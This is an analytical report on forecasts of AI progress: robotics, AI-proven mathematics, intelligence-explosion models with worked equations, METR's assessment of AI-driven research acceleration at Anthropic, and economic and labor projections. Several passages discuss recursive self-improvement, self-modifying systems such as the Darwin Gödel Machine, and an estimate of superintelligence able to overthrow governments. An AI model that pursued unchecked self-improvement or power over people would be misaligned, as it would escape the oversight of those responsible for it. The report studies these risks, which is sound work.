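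The higher score matters more for judging whether AI can replace a worker, since an employer would use the model with the best software available, while the lower score matters more for judging whether the model can learn as people do. The next step would be to try OpenAI's harness, unchanged, on other kinds of unfamiliar problems. If Astra still did well, the harness would be a general aid to memory, like a notebook. If engineers had to adapt it each time, the sceptics would have a good case that part of the ability belongs to the engineers.

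Even the lower score is over 100 times the best score from about six months earlier. That is very hard to explain if language models can only repeat what they have seen. But the games are small and have a definite way to win, unlike many of the new problems people face at work.

### Physical work

Physical work matters for forecasts of HLMI but hardly at all for LEAP's forecasts of AGI, which leave out mainly physical occupations.

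AAAI's chapter on embodied AI explains why robots might be slow to arrive. Text leaves out the common sense that writers assume their readers share, such as how hard to grip an egg. Video shows what people do, but an AI that only watches can't learn how to act itself. It learns which things tend to happen together. A robot can push something and find out what the push causes. Robots therefore need their own experience, but collecting it in the real world is slow and sometimes breaks things.

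Simulation is the main way around this, since a simulated robot can practise millions of times without damage. Some researchers doubt that simulations are realistic enough for success in them to carry over to real robots. Of the respondents to AAAI's survey who answered the questions on this topic, 20 percent called robotics essential for research on embodied AI and another 52 percent called it useful.

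Despite these difficulties, the chapter finds no intrinsic obstacle to robots that match or surpass people, and suggests that researchers may already have some or even most of the building blocks. It also acknowledges that a body is not strictly necessary for learning about cause and effect. The doubts are mainly about how long it will take robots to cope with messy real-world conditions.

One of the few precise forecasts is about driverless cars. In 2025, the median LEAP expert expected them to provide 20 percent of US ride-hailing trips by 2030, as Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The median superforecaster expected 8 percent, and the share in late 2024 was 0.27 percent, according to a summary by the technology blogger Irving Wladawsky-Berger. To reach 20 percent by the end of 2030, the share would have to double about once a year.

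Even the superforecasters' figure implies about thirtyfold growth, so both groups expected self-driving to spread, though they disagreed about how quickly. These forecasts depend partly on what the cars can do and partly on whether companies build the fleets and get permission to run them. Driving is also only one physical skill, and even a car that drives perfectly would be little evidence of when a robot will be able to fix a leaking pipe in an old house.

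### Original science

LEAP's experts disagree about scientific discovery more than about almost anything else described here. Murphy and colleagues asked them how likely AI is to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven famous mathematics problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one when the experts answered. The median answer was 60 percent, but a quarter of the experts said more than 81 percent and another quarter said less than 30 percent.

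The median expert gave AI a 20 percent chance of substantially helping to solve "a highly complex mathematical problem" by 2030, according to Wladawsky-Berger, who seems to be describing the same question. One of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, always have well-behaved solutions. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI said that its AI had solved it. OpenAI reportedly used up to 10,000 agents and many millions of dollars' worth of computing, according to the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

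On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts from the same unreleased model, The Next Web reports in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Klainerman counts work on four Millennium Prize Problems among the recent claims, but at least two of these are only partial results. The manuscript on the Hodge conjecture covers only a special class of cases, and the one related to the Riemann hypothesis concerns a region where a certain function is never zero, a much weaker result than the hypothesis itself.

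Mathematicians have not yet confirmed all of this. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A person still has to check that the Lean statement matches the intended one, but this is much less work than checking the proof. OpenAI says that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Klainerman writes that many of the claimed results are correct, but this does not confirm the Navier–Stokes solution in particular, which other mathematicians have yet to accept.

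If it holds up, it would settle LEAP's question 14 years before the deadline. One event would not prove a 25 percent forecast wrong, but it would count against the quarter of the panel who gave less than 30 percent.

The result on another LEAP question is less uncertain. The median expert predicted that the best AI would score 75 percent by 2030 on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student several days. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the harder fourth tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch AI had corrected many faulty problems since the forecast, so the tests differ slightly, but that can't explain such a large miss.

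But proving theorems is only part of mathematics, and Klainerman thinks it is the less creative part. He contrasts Niels Abel with Évariste Galois. Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots can solve equations of the fifth degree or higher. Galois explained why by connecting each equation to the symmetries of its solutions, and his ideas changed the whole of algebra. Mathematicians have since largely forgotten Abel's proof. By this comparison, the proofs of 2026 show that AI can prove theorems as Abel did, but not whether it could develop ideas like Galois's.

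Klainerman doubts that AI could come up with an idea like calculus, for two reasons. Companies train AI toward goals that people supply, such as predicting the next word or writing faster code, and nobody can write down a goal that would lead AI to invent calculus. Language models also learn from finished texts, which leave out the thinking that led to the ideas in them. Hassabis similarly says that coming up with breakthrough conjectures is "much harder" than proving existing ones.

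The first reason is weaker than it looks, because a training goal can produce abilities that nobody asked for. People invented calculus, for example, with brains that evolved for other purposes. Klainerman accepts this up to a point, but he thinks such surprises stay within a space of possibilities that people have laid out in advance. He does not show that new mathematical concepts lie outside that space. He also believes the mind is more than the physical processes of the brain, and readers who don't share that belief have less reason to expect a permanent limit.

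Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, expects the opposite. In July he predicted that within a few years AI would be superhuman at mathematics, including at proposing conjectures and insightful definitions. Klainerman calls this irresponsible. The two could settle much of their argument by watching whether mathematicians find concepts invented by AI useful enough to adopt in their own work, rather than by counting the problems AI solves.

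Not all forecasts of human-level AI depend on whether AI can invent important concepts, because very few mathematicians have invented one as Galois did. An AI that never did so wouldn't meet Hassabis's definition of AGI, but it might well meet LEAP's, which only requires AI to beat a professional at the 90th percentile.

LEAP's experts were similarly divided about medicine. Murphy and colleagues asked what share of 2040 sales of recently approved US drugs would come from drugs discovered with AI methods that became available after 2022. The top quartile of experts said at least 50 percent, and the bottom quartile said 10 percent or less. The experts' median was 25 percent, while the superforecasters' figure was 45 percent. This was the only area where Wladawsky-Berger found the superforecasters more optimistic than the experts.

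The superforecasters may have noticed how easily a drug could count as an AI discovery under the question's wording. If almost every drug company uses some recent AI tool by the 2030s, a large share of new drugs could qualify even if people had most of the important ideas. A low forecast is also ambiguous, because it could come from someone who doubts that AI will find good drugs or from someone who expects it to find many in the 2030s but thinks most will still be in clinical trials in 2040.

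## Will AI speed up its own development?

The missing abilities would matter much less to forecasts if AI could do the research needed to develop them. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that the first "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people needed to make, because it could design better machines. AI now does part of the research at the companies that build it. Experts disagree about whether this will speed up progress somewhat or set off an intelligence explosion.

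### The feedback argument

The case for an explosion has four steps:

1. AI becomes able to do nearly all the work of AI research, from proposing ideas to writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results.
2. The company that built it runs many copies, which together do more research than its human staff could.
3. That research produces better AI, which does the next round of research faster.
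4. Each improvement therefore arrives sooner than the last, and progress keeps speeding up until it meets some limit.

Some economic models predict that progress that takes many years at the current rate would then take months, according to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*.

The conclusion in step 4 does not necessarily follow, because each further improvement takes more work as researchers use up the easy ideas. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) cites Bloom and colleagues, who found that research effort rose while its productivity fell across a range of industries, products and firms. AI could keep getting better at research, but not as fast as the research gets harder.

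### A simple model

A small model shows what decides the race between better researchers and harder problems. Let *S* be the level of AI software, meaning how much research AI can do in a day on a fixed set of chips. Let *K* be all the AI research that anyone has done so far. The model connects the two with a single number, *r*:

$$S = K^{r}$$

If *r* is 1, doubling the total research done so far doubles the software level. The same doubling multiplies the level by 1.6 if *r* is 0.7 and by 2.3 if *r* is 1.2.

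Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same. Research then accumulates at a speed equal to the software level:

$$\frac{dK}{dt} = S$$

For *S* to double, *K* has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), because raising that factor to the power *r* gives 2. Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But the software is now twice as good, so AI does this research twice as fast. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives the time each doubling takes compared with the last:

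$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r - 1}$$

With *r* at 1.2, each doubling needs 1.78 times as much research as the one before and takes 0.89 times as long. With *r* at 0.7, it needs 2.69 times as much research and takes 1.35 times as long. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months.

| *r* | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
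| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 7 years 3 months | about 27 years |
| 1 | the same | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 2 months | just over 3 years |

In the last row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that they add up to less than five years, however many doublings there are. Nothing real can improve without limit in five years, so *r* must fall at some point, and the important question is how much AI improves before it does.

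Even if *r* is above 1, an explosion also requires the software to have plenty of room for improvement. If *r* is 1.2, the software has to improve a millionfold before progress is ten times as fast as it was at the start, which takes about four years. If *r* is 2, a hundredfold improvement is enough and takes a year and a half.

### Why nobody knows *r*

The obvious way to estimate *r* is to compare past growth in software and research. Suppose AI software improved 64-fold over some period, which is six doublings, while measured cumulative research grew 32-fold, which is five. Then *r* is 6 divided by 5, or 1.2, which would suggest an explosion. But if the measurement undercounts research growth by a factor of four, the true growth is 128-fold, or seven doublings, so *r* is 0.86 and each doubling of software takes longer than the last.

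Research effort is easy to undercount, because a count of researchers leaves out how skilled they are and how many chips they have for experiments. AI companies have hired more people and bought more chips at the same time, so it is hard to tell which of the two produced the better software. Software progress is also hard to measure, because different tests show different rates of improvement. Even a perfect estimate would describe only the ideas that people have already found, and the next ones could be harder to find.

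### Computing power and slow experiments

In the simple model, software that is twice as good does research twice as fast. That probably overestimates the speedup, because AI researchers also need to test their ideas. Testing a new training method on a large model takes the same number of chips and weeks, whoever thought of the method.

The model can account for this with a second number, *q*. When the software level doubles, research now speeds up by a factor of 2^q instead of 2, and each doubling takes 2^(1/r − q) times as long as the last. If *r* is 1.2 and *q* is 0.7, each doubling takes about 1.10 times as long as the last, so progress slows, although the model without *q* would have predicted an explosion. Progress keeps accelerating only if *r* times *q* is greater than 1, and here it is 0.84.

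Economists call numbers like *r* and *q* elasticities. Each is the percentage by which one thing grows when another grows by 1 percent. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) build a series of more detailed models and find that whether AI progress accelerates depends on the product of the elasticities around each feedback loop.

A stricter limit is that some experiments can't start until others have finished, even if a company runs thousands of copies of an AI side by side. If a tenth of a project's time goes to waiting that nothing can shorten, even infinitely fast researchers could finish it at most ten times faster. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a report for Epoch AI by the economist Phil Trammell on how such constraints could delay a technological singularity even after AI has automated research.

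These limits can change too. More efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments, and a better researcher needs fewer experiments to reach the same conclusion. Companies also keep buying chips, partly with what they earn from better AI. This is also a feedback loop, but a slower one, because building a data center takes much longer than changing a program.

### What researchers and forecasters think of the argument

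AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked 299 researchers how likely a version of the argument was to be broadly correct. In this version, if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and this loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years.

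| Answer | Share of 299 researchers |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 20% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 23% |

Of the researchers surveyed, 47 percent doubted the argument for an intelligence explosion and 29 percent believed it. But the median answer was "about even chance", and counting each answer as the midpoint of its probability range gives an average of about 44 percent. Most of these researchers did not dismiss an intelligence explosion, though few were confident of one.

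The argument starts from AI that already does nearly all research, so the 44 percent is not a forecast that an explosion will happen. Someone could find the reasoning convincing and still expect such AI only in 2100. The question also concerns technology in general, so the argument as worded would fail if AI software improved ten times faster but medicine and energy technology did not.

AI Impacts asked other randomly chosen respondents what would happen after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives. The median estimates from 298 respondents were a 20 percent chance that technological improvement would become dramatically faster, such as tenfold, within two years of its arrival, and an 80 percent chance within thirty. Another 282 respondents gave median estimates of a 10 percent chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years, and a 60 percent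 chance within thirty.

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), by definition, can do every task of an AI researcher better and more cheaply than a person. The typical respondent therefore thought a very fast explosion unlikely even while accepting that machines could do the research. The thirty-year answers are much higher, but they also cover slower routes, such as decades of building factories and laboratories.

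These answers all date from October 2023, when AI could do little research by itself. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute designed a wave of its LEAP panel around the idea that AI could set off an explosion by improving AI development. The institute asked panelists to forecast things that should change if the idea is right, but did not ask how likely an explosion is.

On hard programming problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost immediately reached the score of 33 percent that the median expert had forecast for 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that forecasts varied widely, with a quarter of the superforecasters expecting a score of at least 60 percent by that year.

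Another measure was the value of leading AI companies per employee, which should rise sharply if AI does the work of researchers. The median expert expected it to rise from $14.2 million to $20 million by the end of 2030 and to $32 million by 2040. Experts also gave an even chance that by the end of 2032 three companies with no more than five full-time employees would each be worth at least $10 billion. These forecasts look more like steady growth than an explosion, but they are indirect evidence. A company whose AI does all its research might still hire thousands of salespeople, and some panelists attributed high valuations to a bubble.

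The assumption of fixed hardware conflicts with the panel's forecast for data centers. The median expert expected the capacity of the world's largest data centers to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by the end of 2030, doubling about every four and a half years. Computing power will grow faster than that, because chips also do more computation per watt over time. But if software started doubling every few months, hardware would be nearly fixed by comparison.

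### How much AI research does AI already do?

AI companies publish figures on this that are informative but hard to check. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it.

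The same month, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern" that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities, and Help Net Security reports that they had to step in on more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI is aiming for a full AI researcher by March 2028.

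Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extended Anthropic's trend and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Extending a trend in AI's share of the work is unreliable because AI takes over the easiest work first. If people still had to do the last tenth of the work at their old speed, research as a whole could go at most ten times faster, however good AI became at the rest.

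Anthropic also reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, considers a researcher who used to spend half their time coding, and for whom each piece of code needed a matching amount of thinking and planning. Even if coding became instantaneous, this researcher could produce at most twice as much code, because the thinking and planning for each piece would take as long as before. The real increase was eightfold, so thinking and planning can't have limited output that strictly. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone more than doubled how much a researcher gets done.

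Kwa's conclusion depends on each line of code being worth as much as before and on code being no wordier. But one reader commented on his note that AI let them test more product ideas in code, and that they still found good ones only about as often as before. If that is typical, much of the extra code is low-effort testing. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with him, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did.

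Surveys are an imperfect way to measure how much AI helps people. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents reported working three times as fast at the median, but said the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. People may use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, and doing those faster adds little value. The same respondents' estimates show steady rather than explosive growth. They put the increase in value at a factor of 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and expected 2.5 by March 2027.

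Surveys inside a company can be weaker evidence. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic issued in February and found that a survey of how staff used AI provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR's reasons included the sample size, the framing of the questions and earlier research showing that people answer such questions inaccurately.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

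The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From August to October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including test results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. In its main measurement, scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index rose 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

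If Anthropic had simply started buying chips more quickly, its faster progress would not be evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025 (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Taken literally, the 80 percent estimate means that Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help, and is progressing twice as fast with it.

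There are several reasons to treat the doubling with caution. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast. The acceleration is clearest in models that the public can't use, and thezvi concedes that someone looking only at released models could have argued that there was one jump, at Claude Mythos, and no lasting change of pace.

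The most striking estimate, which deserves the least weight, comes from informal polls on Anthropic's Slack, where staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR considered this very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and a gain for one person doesn't carry over to the whole company. The gap between 12 and 2 is roughly what we would expect if AI were speeding up some parts of the work enormously and others hardly at all.

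Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check but said publishing the details could help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, "but it's hard to say exactly how much."

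The investigation also showed how much a company's public account can leave out. Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, but of less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version added that it seemed plausible the company had exceeded that factor. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, and said that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

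### Can the loop sustain itself?

A doubled pace does not mean an explosion has begun. Cunningham and colleagues fitted their model to the existing data in September 2026, before METR published its findings. Their rough calculation suggests that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough to produce self-sustaining acceleration, though they appear to be getting stronger.

The simple model shows how the two results are compatible. If chips and staff keep growing at a steady rate, the effect of the feedback depends on the product of *r* and *q*, which is the strength of the loop. At a strength of 0.5, every 1 percent of extra research improves software enough to add another 0.5 percent, then 0.25 percent, and so on, for a total of 2 percent. The feedback therefore doubles the rate of progress but doesn't keep accelerating it. Progress would settle at five times its original rate at a strength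 of 0.8, and at ten times at 0.9. It would keep accelerating only if the strength reached 1.

A twofold acceleration could therefore be the full effect of a feedback loop with half the strength needed for an explosion, or an early stage of a stronger one. METR can't yet tell which. It saw no significant bottlenecks in ideas, chips or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it has little confidence in that finding. A second measurement a year later would help, because the pace would stay near its new level if the loop were weak and rise again if it were strong.

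Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow from broad abilities. AI systems might keep scoring higher on tests of AI research without improving much at other valuable work. METR's evidence can't rule this out, because it comes mainly from tasks with clear answers.

The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman doubts that current systems show anything like self-sustaining improvement, though he discusses two that improve parts of themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine repeatedly changes its own coding software and tests the results, and some of the changes make it better at finding the next ones. AlphaEvolve improves algorithms, including some used to train its own language model. Klainerman compares these systems to attempts to create life in a laboratory. After seventy years, chemists can make many of the components of a cell but can't get them to sustain one another.

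The comparison with a cell sets a higher standard than the feedback argument does. A cell has to survive without chemists, whereas an AI company can rely on people, chips and automatic tests indefinitely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point, but also warns that AI doing more of the research does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process. Progress could become ten times as fast even if people still chose every goal.

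Klainerman has a stronger case when he predicts that people will continue to make the improvements that require new ideas or fundamental changes of design. If today's methods have a limit and only people can find better ones, AI will speed up its own development only until it reaches that limit, and further progress will depend on people. McCandlish summarizes METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own, which gives Klainerman's prediction some support for now.

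Other researchers expect that to change soon. In September 2026, more than 20 of them published a joint paper. They included the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, they wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. The paper matters partly because rival companies and independent academics rarely endorse the same forecast. But automating long projects is only the first step of the feedback argument, and the value of *r* remains as uncertain as before.

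### Kokotajlo and Erdil

Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed on much more than Dwarkesh Patel expected when they appeared on his podcast in November 2026. Their main disagreement is over the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. Patel reports Kokotajlo's estimate as above 50 percent and Erdil's as around 20 percent. In the conversation, Erdil gave 10 to 20 percent for the next three years.

Erdil says they differ over the "software-only singularity", the idea that AI could keep speeding up its own development by using a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data more and more efficiently. This loop could continue through many orders of magnitude of improvement before it stops, and might produce ten years of progress in six months. He does not rule this out, but he thinks the existing evidence is too weak to justify a high probability.

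Making ten years of progress in six months means progressing twenty times as fast. In the simple model, the software would have to improve 400-fold after AI takes over all the research to reach that pace if *r* is 2, and 64 million-fold if *r* is 1.2. If *r* is below 1, it would never reach that pace. Erdil's doubt is reasonable because *r* is so poorly known, but the task may be easier than it looks in the model, because replacing a few thousand researchers with a much larger number of AI copies could make research several times faster before the software improves at all.

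Kokotajlo bases his argument on how close AI companies seem to be to fully automating their research, which he thinks is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. He expects progress to accelerate after that, probably by a lot, though he acknowledges some uncertainty. He also expects the acceleration to remove many of AI's current limitations, including data inefficiency, which means that AI needs far more examples than a person does to learn the same thing. If he is right, AI companies don't have to solve that problem before progress accelerates, because AI will solve it during the acceleration.

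Kokotajlo's forecast requires both full automation and a large acceleration before 2029. For both to be more likely than not to happen, at least one must have a probability above 70 percent. For illustration, if both men gave automation by then a 75 percent chance, Kokotajlo would reach 53 percent if he thought a large acceleration 70 percent likely once AI does the research, and Erdil would reach 20 percent if he thought it 27 percent likely. Two people who agreed about how good AI is at research could therefore differ this much because of one number that nobody has measured well.

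Both men think society needs a plan, whichever of them is right. They also agree that the United States should stop antagonizing China if a global treaty turns out to be necessary. They disagree about how well AI would treat people if it were much more powerful, and about how reassuring it is that current AI systems mostly seem nice.

Paul Christiano and Patel, who have also taken part in these recent discussions, are closer to Kokotajlo. Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). That is higher than Erdil's figure, and for a much shorter period. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but he still says that today's models can't automate all office work because they lack basic learning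 abilities (Patel, 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*). Like Kokotajlo, he can hold both views because AI would not need those abilities to begin improving itself.

Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games store, and control robots well enough to fold laundry and do other simple physical tasks at roughly human speed.

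## How fast will better AI change work and the economy?

AI could speed up its own development while most people's work changes much more slowly, because businesses have to buy it, find uses for it and often rearrange their work around it. People who agree about what AI will be able to do in 2030 still disagree about whether the economy will then grow slightly faster or many times faster.

### Why the effects could take decades

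*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, splits the path from a new AI method to a changed economy into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people and firms start using the products, and organisations change how they work to get the most out of them. Narayanan's slides with the same title give language models, AI code editors and individuals who create simple apps as examples of the first three stages.

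Products can arrive years after the methods behind them. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. But their improvement took over two decades, because safety limited how quickly developers could expand each round of driving.

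Hospitals also have reasons to adopt AI slowly. Epic, a medical software company, built a sepsis prediction tool that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help find cases the doctor has missed.

People also take time to start using the AI tools they already have. In August 2024, 40 percent of US adults used generative AI, but it helped with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that just before GPT-5 came out, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used its "thinking" models on any given day, although those models had been available for almost a year. Use rose dramatically once GPT-5 switched between models automatically. This also helps their critics, because it shows that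 poor product design was part of the reason for the slow uptake, along with people's habits.

Reorganisation usually takes longest, which is why electricity took decades to raise productivity in manufacturing. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned whole factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained them. Nobody knew the best arrangement in advance, so each industry had to experiment.

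### The bottleneck arithmetic

Suppose a process takes ten hours of work, and AI makes six of those hours free and instant while the other four stay as they were. In 100 hours, the staff used to complete the process 10 times. Now they can complete it 25 times. Output rises by a factor of only 2.5, even though AI does 60 percent of the work for nothing. In general, if AI removes a share *a* of the working time, output can rise at most by a factor of

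$$\frac{1}{1-a}$$

| Share of working time that AI removes | Most that output can rise |
|---|---|
| 60% | 2.5 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

If AI already does six hours of a ten-hour job instantly, making it better at that part of the job saves no more time. To save more, AI has to do the other four hours as well, or the business has to find a way to do without them. Those hours might be spent visiting a building site, winning over a client or getting a regulator's approval. Even if AI does 99 percent of the work, output still depends on how many people are available to do the last 1 percent.

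The real gain is usually smaller than the limit. If checking the AI's work takes an hour, five hours remain and output only doubles. The people whose time AI frees may not be able to do the remaining work, and customers may not want 2.5 times as much of the product. Narayanan and Kapoor also find that AI tends to help with parts of a process that weren't slowing it down, because earlier technologies had already made those parts faster. In law, they add, competitors use much of the gain to try to outdo each other, which adds little of value to society.

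### Could AI workers skip the delay?

The argument against a long delay is that AI, unlike electricity, could help with its own adoption. People had to redesign factories around electric motors, but AI that could do everything an office worker does could read the manuals, use the same software and ask colleagues when it got stuck. Companies could bring it in much as they already take on new employees, which doesn't take decades. New companies could also start with AI staff and take customers from older ones that are slow to change.

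In the ten-hour example, such AI would do all ten hours. A company could then expand by buying computing power instead of finding more people, and spend some of the extra income on more computing power. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews models in which the growth rate keeps rising because of this kind of feedback, provided that AI can automate both production and research. It also cites a 2024 paper by Erdil and Besiroglu, who saw roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if people develop AI that can broadly replace human labor.

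Slow effects today don't refute this argument, since AI can't yet replace most workers. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually "at first" but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay even contains a little evidence for faster replacement, since it mentions substantial job losses among copywriters and translators. Much of their work is producing text, which clients can get from AI without reorganising anything.

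Narayanan and Kapoor think the remaining obstacles lie mostly outside AI systems, so better AI won't remove them. Organisations don't write down much of what they know, so AI might have to learn it separately inside each one. Laws and liability apply however capable the AI is. They also expect that as AI makes a task cheap, the task will lose value and people will move to work that nobody has automated, including jobs that don't exist yet.

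Unwritten knowledge is the weakest of these obstacles, because new human employees start without it too and learn it on the job. AI could do the same if AI companies solve continual learning. Legal limits are a better reason to expect delay, although governments that want faster growth can relax them. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

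### What economists and AI specialists forecast

Karger and colleagues separated beliefs about AI from beliefs about the economy. In a survey for the Forecasting Research Institute between October 2025 and February 2026, they asked people for their overall forecasts, and then for forecasts that assumed slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030.

In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses every freelance software engineer, paralegal and customer service agent. It cuts research that would have taken years down to months or even days, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today. The scenarios describe what AI can do, and respondents had to judge for themselves how much businesses would use it. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent.

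The survey took eight hours on average, and only 3 percent of the 4,866 experts contacted completed it, even though it paid $100 an hour. The final sample included 69 economists, 52 AI specialists (about half from AI companies and half from policy organisations), superforecasters and members of the public. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the group of famous economists the researchers had approached. Reweighting the answers by experience and continent made little difference, but it can't show how economists unwilling to spend eight hours on the survey would have answered.

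The table gives each group's median forecasts. Growth is the average annual growth of the US economy, after inflation, from 2045 to 2049. Participation is the share of US adults in 2050 who have a job or are looking for one. Growth has recently averaged 2.4 percent, and participation was 62.6 percent at the start of 2025.

| Group | Growth, overall forecast | Growth, if AI progress is rapid | Participation, overall forecast | Participation, if AI progress is rapid |
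|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI specialists | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| US public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

At the 3.5 percent annual growth that the economists forecast, the economy would double in about 20 years. At the AI specialists' 5.3 percent, it would double in about 13. That is a large difference, but both forecasts are far below the growth of around 30 percent that some writers on AI have discussed. Forecasts also differ more within each group than between the two groups. A typical economist thought growth in the late 2040s could be anywhere from 1 to 7 percent after rapid AI progress, a range that easily includes the AI specialists' median.

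Much of the fall in participation would happen without AI, because the population is ageing. In the slow scenario, economists expected 59.2 percent of adults to be in the labor force in 2050, 4.2 percentage points more than in the rapid scenario. In today's adult population of about 270 million, that difference is 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million.

Economists expected unemployment of only 6 percent in 2030 even with rapid AI progress, while Dario Amodei has suggested 10 to 20 percent within about the same time. These figures somewhat overstate the disagreement because people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. But the economists expected labor force participation to fall by only about three percentage points by 2030, so most of the disagreement remains.

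Assuming rapid AI progress, the AI specialists expected faster economic growth than economists did, but a lower median household income. They forecast $95,000 in 2050, while economists forecast $100,000. They expected workers' share of national income to fall from 55 to 40 percent, while economists expected it to fall to 45 percent. Among economists, 72 percent wanted governments to respond with retraining, but only 14 percent supported guaranteed jobs, compared with 57 percent of the public.

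### Do they disagree about AI or about economics?

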